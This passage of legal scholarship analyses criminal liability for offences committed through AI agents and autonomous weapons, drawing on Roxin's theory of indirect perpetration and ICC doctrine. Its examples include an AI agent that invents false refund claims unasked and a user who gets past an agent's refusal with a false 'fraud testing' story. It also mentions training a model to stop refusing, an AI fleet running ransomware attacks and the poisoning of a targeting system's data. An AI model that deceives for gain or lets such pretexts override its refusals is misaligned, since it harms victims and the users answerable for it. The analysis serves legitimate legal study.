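Botnets are an easy case because they mostly follow the attacker's commands. In *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht*, Gleß and Weigend (2014) reached the same conclusion for systems that learn. A manufacturer who deliberately programs a self-driving car to run over cyclists is a direct perpetrator, however intelligent the car may be. Mark Dsouza, whom Navarro-Dolmestch quotes, argues more generally that a tool does not stop being a tool because its user cannot fully predict it. That seems right, since a firework thrown into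 a crowd is still a tool even though the thrower can predict little of what it will do.

### Which objections would weaken

The argument that an AI system has no will for anyone to dominate is the most vulnerable to technical progress. Developers now train AI systems to refuse harmful requests, and users sometimes get round the training with a false story. If the woman's agent declines to file the claims until she tells it that the shop has hired her to test its fraud checks, her lie plays much the same role as the doctor's. One can still deny that the refusal reflects a will, but it is no longer obvious that a machine could not have "acted differently" with better information.

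Gleß and Weigend pointed out that many German lawyers treat guilt as something society ascribes to people and not as a fact about their brains, so society could in principle ascribe it to a machine. They would require the machine to be able to judge its own conduct by ethical standards, and they thought punishment would make sense only if it could also experience a sanction as blame. The argument that machines cannot act would weaken similarly, because it depends on how much self-direction an "act" requires.

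More capable systems would not necessarily make better intermediaries. A child can be an innocent agent because the child is not responsible. If a machine became fully responsible, the responsibility principle would normally make the user an instigator. Joerden's comparison therefore works only for a machine that has a will someone can dominate but is not fully responsible for its conduct. Such machines may come to exist, but the category would be fairly narrow.

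Progress in AI does not change the meaning of the word "another". Teichmann argues that the legislature deliberately separated committing an offence oneself from committing it through another, and that reading machines into the second phrase would be analogy rather than interpretation. Article 103(2) of the German constitution, which requires a prior written law for every punishment, forbids courts to extend criminal liability by analogy. This reading of the text is persuasive, but it matters less in practice where the user is a direct perpetrator anyway and faces the same range of punishment. The ban on analogy matters most where treating a machine as "another" would make someone liable who would otherwise go free, or make them punishable at an earlier stage.

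The Spanish and Turkish codes also require another person, although their references to an instrument make them seem easier to apply to machines. Article 28 of the Spanish Criminal Code covers people who commit an offence by means of another whom they use as an instrument, and article 37(2) of the Turkish code is similar. A machine is certainly an instrument, but in both provisions the word describes how the perpetrator uses the other person and does not remove the need for one. A legislature could remove that requirement in a single sentence, but a court would face the same difficulty as in Germany.

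American federal law avoids most of this problem. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would be a federal offence when "directly performed by him or another". The provision does not specify who or what must do the act, only that it would be an offence if a person had performed it, so the use of an AI agent seems to be no obstacle. The distinction between perpetrator and accomplice also matters less, because § 2(a) makes people who aid or induce an offence punishable as principals too. The word "willfully" still excludes a user who neither wanted nor expected an offence.

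### One fraud in four variants

German law has two offences that might fit the refund scheme. Ordinary fraud (section 263) requires that a human being be deceived into parting with property. Computer fraud (section 263a) covers, among other things, causing a loss by feeding false data into a computer process. This section assumes for now that the shop's software approves refunds without any human check, so only computer fraud is possible.

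A user who tells an AI agent to file false claims is a direct perpetrator of computer fraud, even if the agent chooses the wording and timing of each claim. Teichmann treats automated transactions in the same way, since the offender brings about the false processing through inputs or a program. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, Tatjana Hörnle (2024) explains that whether someone can commit an offence by means of a robot depends on the statute's wording and the interest it protects. For sexual offences that require bodily contact, one might argue that the robot's touch is not the offender's, but Hörnle would not insist that the offender's own body be involved. The offence of computer fraud protects property, and nothing in that purpose requires the offender to type the data.

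Suppose a user sets a lawful goal and the agent commits fraud unasked. She tells it to recover whatever shops owe her, and it finds some real overcharges but invents others because those bring in money too. She neither knows about this nor expects it. She is not liable for computer fraud, which requires intent, and German law has no general offence of negligent fraud that would cover her carelessness. Calling the agent an intermediary would not help the prosecutor, since an indirect perpetrator also needs intent. The shop may be able to recover its money in a civil court.

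If the agent controlled a vehicle and killed someone, its operator could be guilty of negligent homicide. Gleß and Weigend reject the defence that an autonomous machine is unpredictable, comparing it to a zoo director who lets a tiger out and then points to the unpredictable nature of wild animals. Some harm is always foreseeable, so the standard of care has to limit liability. They weigh the machine's usefulness against its dangers and still demand careful design, thorough testing, warnings and continued monitoring. A manufacturer may be allowed to sell a self-driving car that has stopped unexpectedly in a few rare situations, but must recall it if harmful behaviour turns out not to be rare.

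The operator might also argue that the machine's own decision broke the link between the operator's carelessness and the death. Gleß and Weigend reject this argument as long as machines cannot form a will of their own. Even if that changed, they would hold the operator responsible until machines could be punished, since otherwise nobody would answer for the gravest harm. They are more open to treating some machine failures as an ordinary risk of life. In 2014 they saw the privacy risks of search engines this way, and they expected the same of driverless cars once these were commonplace. Operators would then answer only for avoidable errors in design or programming. This limit on liability matters more now that AI agents are much more common, but familiarity alone is a poor reason to excuse a danger that an operator could easily have reduced.

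The woman's position changes if she reads the agent's log, sees the invented claims and lets it continue, because she then knows what it is doing. Gleß and Weigend argue that since a machine's operator creates a heightened risk, the operator has a duty to monitor the machine and respond to known harm. They discuss this duty mainly for manufacturers, so it is less certain that a private user would be criminally liable for failing to stop the agent. The case would be simpler if she started the agent again.

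**The user foresees and accepts the fraud.** She knows from an earlier run that the agent invents claims, but she gives it the same lawful instruction again. German law counts this as intent because she recognises that the offence is possible and accepts it. Computer fraud also requires the aim of obtaining a financial benefit, and she wants the money. When the agent cheats, she is a direct perpetrator, because she created an impermissible risk by starting a system she knew was prone to cheating, and the shop's loss is the realisation of that risk. Her uncertainty about the result is no defence, just as it is no defence for the terrorist with the time bomb in Herzberg's example.

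Calling the agent an intermediary would not give her any more control over the offence. Indirect perpetration is still more tempting here than when she orders the fraud outright, because Roxin's perpetrator decides whether and how the offence happens, and she left much of that to the agent. Her control consists in starting a process whose danger she understands and could have avoided. Evidence is the harder problem, because a prosecutor would have to prove what she thought about a risk that the agent's developer may have described in documentation she may never have read. If she sincerely trusted that a new setting would prevent the cheating, she was only careless and is not guilty of computer fraud.

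**The AI system deceives an employee, who makes the payment.** The woman has again ordered the false claims, but now a clerk at the shop reads them, believes them and pays. This is ordinary fraud, and the woman is a direct perpetrator who used the agent to tell her lies. The offender's act in fraud is the deception, and the definition of the offence already includes the victim's mistaken payment. The clerk's role therefore differs from the nurse's, and from that of the employee in a similar example by Teichmann, who is tricked into running a script that deletes data. That employee performs the prohibited act by deleting the data, so the person behind the trick may commit the data offence through the employee.

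She would be an indirect perpetrator if a deceived human took over *her* part, for instance if she persuaded a friend that the claims were genuine and the friend submitted them. A manufacturer who secretly builds a fraud into an AI system and sells it to an unsuspecting customer is also an indirect perpetrator. The customer is the "other", and the AI system is the customer's tool. If the woman had only set a lawful goal and had neither foreseen nor accepted the lies, the clerk's involvement would not make her liable.

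### What the label changes

Suppose a user running a refund scheme gives the order on Monday, and the agent is due to file the claims on Friday. On one German view, an indirect perpetrator's attempt begins when the intermediary is released to act, which could mean Monday. Teichmann thinks this makes no sense for software, because software makes no decision that could mark the step from preparation to attempt. He would place the start of the attempt at the point when the danger to the victim is close, for example when malicious code starts to run, which suggests Friday for the refund scheme. The two approaches may differ less in practice, because German scholars also disagree about when an attempt begins if someone sets a trap and waits. A user who can still cancel the order on Thursday has arguably not given up control of events under either approach.

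The label also affects liability for results that nobody planned. She orders twenty false claims, but the agent files two thousand, some with a different shop. If the agent were a person, the extra claims would be an excess by the intermediary, for which the person behind is not normally liable as a perpetrator. If it is a tool, Teichmann would ask whether the extra loss realises the danger she created or results from an atypical course of events, and how far her intent extended. She may find it hard to deny responsibility for the number of claims if she knew the agent tended to repeat whatever worked. Her liability for the claims against the other shop is more doubtful.

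Under Hallevy's separate model for such cases, someone who plans one offence through an AI system is also liable for a further offence that was its natural, probable and foreseeable consequence. As far as this liability rests on negligence, it would not help to establish fraud under German law, but it could matter if the further offence were a killing.

The consequences are greatest for accessory liability, because an AI system cannot be the intentional principal that instigation and assistance require. When a prosecutor fails to prove control over a human intermediary, instigation is often available instead, as it was against the uncle who urged his nephew to kill. It is not available when the intermediary is an AI agent, so the user is either a perpetrator, of an intentional or a negligent offence, or not liable for the result. If someone asks an agent to carry out a murder and it refuses,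 the request is not even attempted instigation, because that offence also requires an attempt to influence another person.

The gap extends to helpers. A friend who supplies stolen order numbers for a fraud that the woman has ordered assists her offence. If the agent commits the fraud unasked and she knows nothing about it, there is no principal for the friend to assist. Navarro-Dolmestch suggests discussing whether accessory liability should extend to acts that "belong" to an *actuante*. This would remove the requirement of an intentional human principal, which in Germany only the legislature could do. The extension may not often be needed, because a friend who knows that the agent will use the numbers to cheat, and supplies them to make sure that it does, may well be the perpetrator.

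## Organisations, autonomous weapons and the limits of the analogy

Someone who orders a fraud through a single AI agent is a direct perpetrator using a tool. That conclusion is harder to defend for autonomous weapons, which the International Committee of the Red Cross defines as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Programmers, manufacturers, operators and commanders all contribute to an attack, but perhaps none of them chose the person who dies. García Alfaraz (2025), in *El uso de las armas autónomas*, argues that such weapons break the control that Roxin's theory depends on.

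### Does unpredictability end control?

García Alfaraz holds that an operator who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against civilians is guilty of intentional homicide, though she leaves open whether he is a direct or an indirect perpetrator. She finds the case harder when a weapon that learns makes an attack nobody chose. Roxin accepted that people can act through long and complicated processes, but only if they control them. The operator of such a weapon only sets its initial parameters, does not know how it reaches its decisions and may be unable to stop it. She therefore doubts that the weapon can be an instrument in Roxin's sense. It is not passive, and its behaviour comes from internal processes that no operator or programmer determines.

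An autonomous weapon's lack of passivity does not by itself rule out control, because Roxin's human intermediaries are not passive either. The nurse decides to give the injection, and the guard at the Berlin Wall decided whether to aim. Nobody could inspect their thoughts. A leader who controls an apparatus need not know who will carry out the order, provided that he has decided what the offence will be. Control fails when what happens differs from what the person decided. If a commander sends a weapon against tanks and it attacks a school, he did not decide to attack a school. If he sends it to kill the people in the school, it does not matter that the weapon chooses the route and the moment.

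García Alfaraz considers making the theory more flexible by tying control to risk rather than to each result. Anyone who creates, activates or maintains an autonomous system without minimum safeguards, and thereby creates an impermissible risk, would then be an indirect perpetrator. She also considers a version based on control over the organisation that designs and supervises the system. This version would aim to prevent technological risks rather than to attribute a particular death to someone, and it would support collective or institutional responsibility.

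Both proposals keep Roxin's term but use it for a different purpose. His test is meant to identify the central figure among people who have all contributed to an offence. Suppose a manufacturer skips target-recognition testing to save time, an official buys the weapon without asking for the results, and a commander deploys it with no means of calling it back. Each has helped to create or maintain the risk without minimum safeguards, so under either proposal each would be an indirect perpetrator, and we could not use the revised test to identify the central figure. The revised test is a version of objective attribution, whose requirements accessories can also meet.

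The organisational proposal is even further from Roxin's theory. His leader orders an offence and is answerable for the killings that follow, whereas a company with poor supervision gives no such order. Its position is closer to Roxin's offences of duty. That may be a sound basis for liability, but the source of the duty has to be set out in law. Liability for failing to intervene also requires that the person could have prevented the harm, and García Alfaraz observes that prevention may be impossible once a weapon operates without human supervision.

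Calling this "control" could also do harm by making careless people look like perpetrators of an intentional killing. If the manufacturer's engineers were careless, they may be guilty of negligent homicide, for which German law does not distinguish perpetrators from accessories. If they foresaw and accepted the deaths, a court can consider whether they were direct perpetrators under the ordinary rules. The idea of control over risk would therefore make the most difference to those who were only careless.

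García Alfaraz excludes criminal liability for harm that was scientifically impossible to foresee, rejects liability without fault, and suggests that administrative law may be a better place for many of the duties involved. She concedes that none of the solutions she reviews is fully satisfactory. She recommends human supervision with a real ability to stop the weapon, secured by a moratorium and then a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons.

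### Ransomware groups and their software

Teichmann takes the opposite approach and confines organisational control to organisations of people. He illustrates the limit with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. In one common arrangement, a developer supplies the code, "affiliates" deploy it against victims, and a central group manages the keys and the payments. Because the affiliates are replaceable, Teichmann accepts that one can discuss whether the central group commits offences through them, although he notes that the doctrine itself is disputed. The software also runs regularly, probably more reliably than any affiliate, but he denies that this makes it an organisation; if a program's regularity were enough, the doctrine would lose what content it has.

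Even the human side of the business does not obviously meet Roxin's conditions. The group operates outside the law, its affiliates have joined in order to commit crimes, and others can replace those who leave, but the group may lack the power to command. If it only rents its software to people who choose their own victims, it has not ordered anything. Teichmann points out that many of these arrangements resemble a market, where criminals buy standard services such as hosting or time on a botnet without any further commitment to each other. Roxin likewise excluded outside suppliers from the apparatus when he discussed the gang that orders forged passports.

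Teichmann would ask who sets the target, timing and intensity of an attack, and who can call it off. He gives weight to the decryption keys, since whoever holds them decides whether the victim's data stay unusable. Holding the keys gives a person power over how long the harm lasts, but it is weaker evidence that the same person decided on the attack.

### A fleet of AI agents

Suppose the central group replaces its affiliates with thousands of copies of one AI model, which find victims, break in and negotiate payments. Neither Teichmann nor García Alfaraz applies Roxin's four conditions to such a fleet one by one, so the following comparison extrapolates from his theory and is not established doctrine.

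The group's leader can give the fleet orders, which seems to satisfy the first condition. But in Roxin's theory, people further down the chain who have the power to command are also perpetrators, such as the camp commandant who passes on an order to kill. If one agent assigns work to a hundred others, it holds the commandant's position, but it is not a person and cannot be convicted.

Detachment from the law is harder to apply to autonomous systems. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to the law that a border guard might have cited is probably its training to refuse harmful requests, together with the provider's power to cut off a customer. A fleet that runs on a commercial service is still subject to both. If the group has downloaded a model and trained it to stop refusing, its fleet resembles Roxin's apparatus much more closely.

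Fungibility makes an order more certain to succeed only if a replacement may decide differently, so this condition is harder to meet than it looks, even though a new copy of a model can replace a failed one in seconds. If ten soldiers each have an independent one-in-two chance of refusing an order, the chance that all ten refuse is one in 1,024. If ten copies of a model have the same one-in-two chance but always respond alike, the chance that all ten refuse is still one in two. Real copies do not behave identically, since their answers can vary between attempts and the group can reword the request. But they share the same training, so an eleventh copy offers much less assurance than an eleventh soldier. A fleet built from several different models would be more like Roxin's apparatus. Shared training may also lead every copy to comply, whereas no army can count on every soldier to do so.

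Roxin's fourth condition is a heightened readiness to act that comes from belonging to the organisation. An autonomous agent's readiness comes mostly from its training and instructions, and it may have been just as ready before it joined the fleet. The practical effect could be the same, because the first agent to receive the order will probably carry it out.

Even if a fleet met all four conditions, the doctrine of organisational control would be unnecessary. It explains how a leader can be a perpetrator even though the person who carries out the order is also guilty. An AI agent bears no guilt, so the leader who orders the attacks is a direct perpetrator. The doctrine would become useful only if the law came to treat machines as fully responsible, and it would then matter a good deal whether copies of an agent all refuse the same orders.

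### An army with fewer soldiers

The same reasoning has an odd consequence for states. Suppose a regime replaces its border guards with guns that detect and shoot fugitives automatically. If the head of state switches them on himself, he is a direct perpetrator of the killings. If he orders a technician to do it, the technician may be the only person through whom he could act. A small technical staff hardly fits Roxin's idea of an organised apparatus of power, especially if its members are irreplaceable. The head of state might then be only an instigator, even though his order now leads to deaths more reliably than when guards could miss on purpose.

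In the East German border case, the leaders were indirect perpetrators even though mines, which kill with nobody present, caused most of the deaths. The people who laid the mines under orders were the intermediaries, so the mines themselves did not have to be. An army with automatic guns also needs people to install, supply and repair them, and its leaders can act through those people if they are numerous and replaceable. As machines take over that work, leaders have fewer people through whom to exercise organisational control. They would not escape liability, but courts would increasingly have to treat them as instigators or as direct users of a weapon.

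### "Through another person" at the International Criminal Court

Some scholars would apply the words "through another person" in article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute to an autonomous weapon, since the other person need not be criminally responsible. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, acknowledges that the wording seems at first to support this view, but objects that an AI system is not a person, at least not yet. That is the better reading, because the clause still requires another person, even if that person need not be guilty. Coco would treat the human user as a direct perpetrator, and adds that the classification matters little because the user is a perpetrator either way.

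Paola Gaeta's 2023 article *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* deals with the requirement of an act. Coco cites it for the view that even the most advanced autonomous weapon is legally only a means of warfare. If that is right, the strike is the act of whoever uses the weapon, and the weapon's autonomy bears much more on what the user knew and intended than on who acted.

In one of Coco's scenarios, a cyberwarfare specialist secretly alters the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and refugee shelters for military targets. The enemy unknowingly deploys the altered system, and its weapons strike civilians, as the specialist intended. Assuming that poisoning the data counts as an "attack", Coco considers the specialist a direct perpetrator of the war crime of attacking civilians and compares the act to pulling a trigger. Marco Sassòli, another international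 lawyer, treats this kind of case as indirect perpetration.

Roxin's theory can support Sassòli's label without calling the software a person. The specialist has exploited the ignorance of the enemy officers who deploy the system, and they are people, in much the same position as the nurse with the syringe. On that analysis, the specialist commits the crime through the officers, and the attack is the strike they launch. The prosecution might then not need to argue that altering data is itself an attack.

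In another scenario, a general under pressure to get results dismisses warnings and deploys an autonomous weapon in a city, although he knows that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. The weapon misidentifies a school as an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers. No deceived person carries out the killings, and the general can easily be said to have used the weapon. The difficulty is his state of mind. Unless another rule applies, article 30 requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Coco notes that the court has generally demanded a high degree of certainty, but the general knew only that such an error could happen again.

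The result could differ under other law. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, and Coco thinks the general could be a principal perpetrator under that standard. The German rule on intent might also cover him if he accepted the risk. At the ICC, even if the weapon were called an intermediary, the prosecution would probably still need evidence that it made such errors so regularly that deaths were practically certain.

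Co-perpetration raises fewer problems when several people knowingly work together. In Coco's variation on the general's case, a data analyst hides the weapon's false identifications, a software engineer overrides its safeguards and the general authorises the strike, as part of a plan that is virtually certain to result in a crime. Each makes an essential contribution. With an autonomous weapon, people do most of their work before the attack begins, so Roxin's requirement of a contribution during the offence might exclude the analyst and the engineer, but the ICC's version of co-perpetration can include them.

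### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

If the general lacks the intent of a perpetrator, a prosecutor might turn to superior responsibility. Under article 28 of the Statute, a military commander can be liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard is attractive because it is lower than the one in article 30.

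Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that command responsibility does not fit autonomous weapons because it presupposes a relationship between individuals. The signs of effective control that the ICC has listed include the power to promote and discipline members of a force and to ensure that they obey orders. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias had replied to this kind of objection that a commander can also withdraw an autonomous weapon, replace it or restrict it to a certain area. Spadaro answers that commanders make such decisions about all their weapons, including missiles, which are not regarded as subordinates.

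She also argues that punishment cannot deter an autonomous weapon, and that a commander cannot train one like a soldier because it lacks common sense and basic morality. The point about training may weaken as developers get better at teaching AI systems to apply general rules in new situations. Another of her objections applies however capable the weapon is. A superior is liable for a crime when a punishable subordinate has fulfilled all its elements, including the mental element. If the weapon cannot commit a crime, its commander has not failed to prevent one within the meaning of article 28. Coco reaches a similar conclusion, but points out that the doctrine still applies when human subordinates misuse an AI system and their commander should have known. Spadaro also thinks the doctrine remains useful for defining what commanders must do to prevent war crimes.

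### When a human approves the target

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, nevertheless propose adapting superior responsibility to AI. They focus on decision-support systems, which recommend targets for a human to approve, and their main examples are Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza. They cite press reports that analysts often spent only twenty seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly checking that the target was male, and that the system was wrong about ten per cent of the time. They would treat such systems as "digital subordinates". Developers, procurement officers and operators could count as commanders alongside military officers, and would be liable for violations they should have known about.

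This would encourage care, but it does not answer Spadaro's objection. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks agency and intent, so a digital subordinate cannot commit the crime that article 28 requires. A developer who wrote part of a program years earlier also does not have effective control over forces in the field.

Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators", with humans liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on a system that makes unlawful attacks more likely. They base this on Germain Katanga's conviction as an accessory, which they read as showing that the ICC can convict someone for a knowing contribution without proof of direct intent to commit the crimes. But Katanga contributed to crimes that other people committed. Coco emphasises that article 25(3)(d), under which Katanga was convicted, refers to a "group of persons" with a common purpose.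 An analyst who reasonably believes that a target is a fighter may have committed no crime, and a computer program cannot serve as the principal instead. Scharf and Bazzy present the change as judicial adaptation that needs no new treaty. But the Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly, so the change looks more like a task for the states that wrote the Statute.

Their account of how people use these systems is more persuasive than the new categories. If approval takes twenty seconds, whoever set the thresholds and the review procedure makes much of the real decision. Roxin's theory may fit this arrangement better than it fits a fully autonomous weapon, because the analysts who give approval are people. In a strict hierarchy they may be replaceable and approve nearly everything they receive. A commander who ordered them to approve lists he knew were full of civilians could perhaps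 commit the crime through them, whether or not they knew enough to be guilty themselves.

A prosecutor would still have to prove that commander's knowledge. With an error rate of ten per cent, any single recommendation is probably right, but about a hundred in every thousand are wrong. A court would have to decide whether it is enough to know that some people on a list are civilians without knowing which, and whether the commander was directing attacks at civilians or mistaking them for fighters. He could say that he expected the analysts to catch the errors, but that would be hard to believe if he had told them to spend only twenty seconds on each name.
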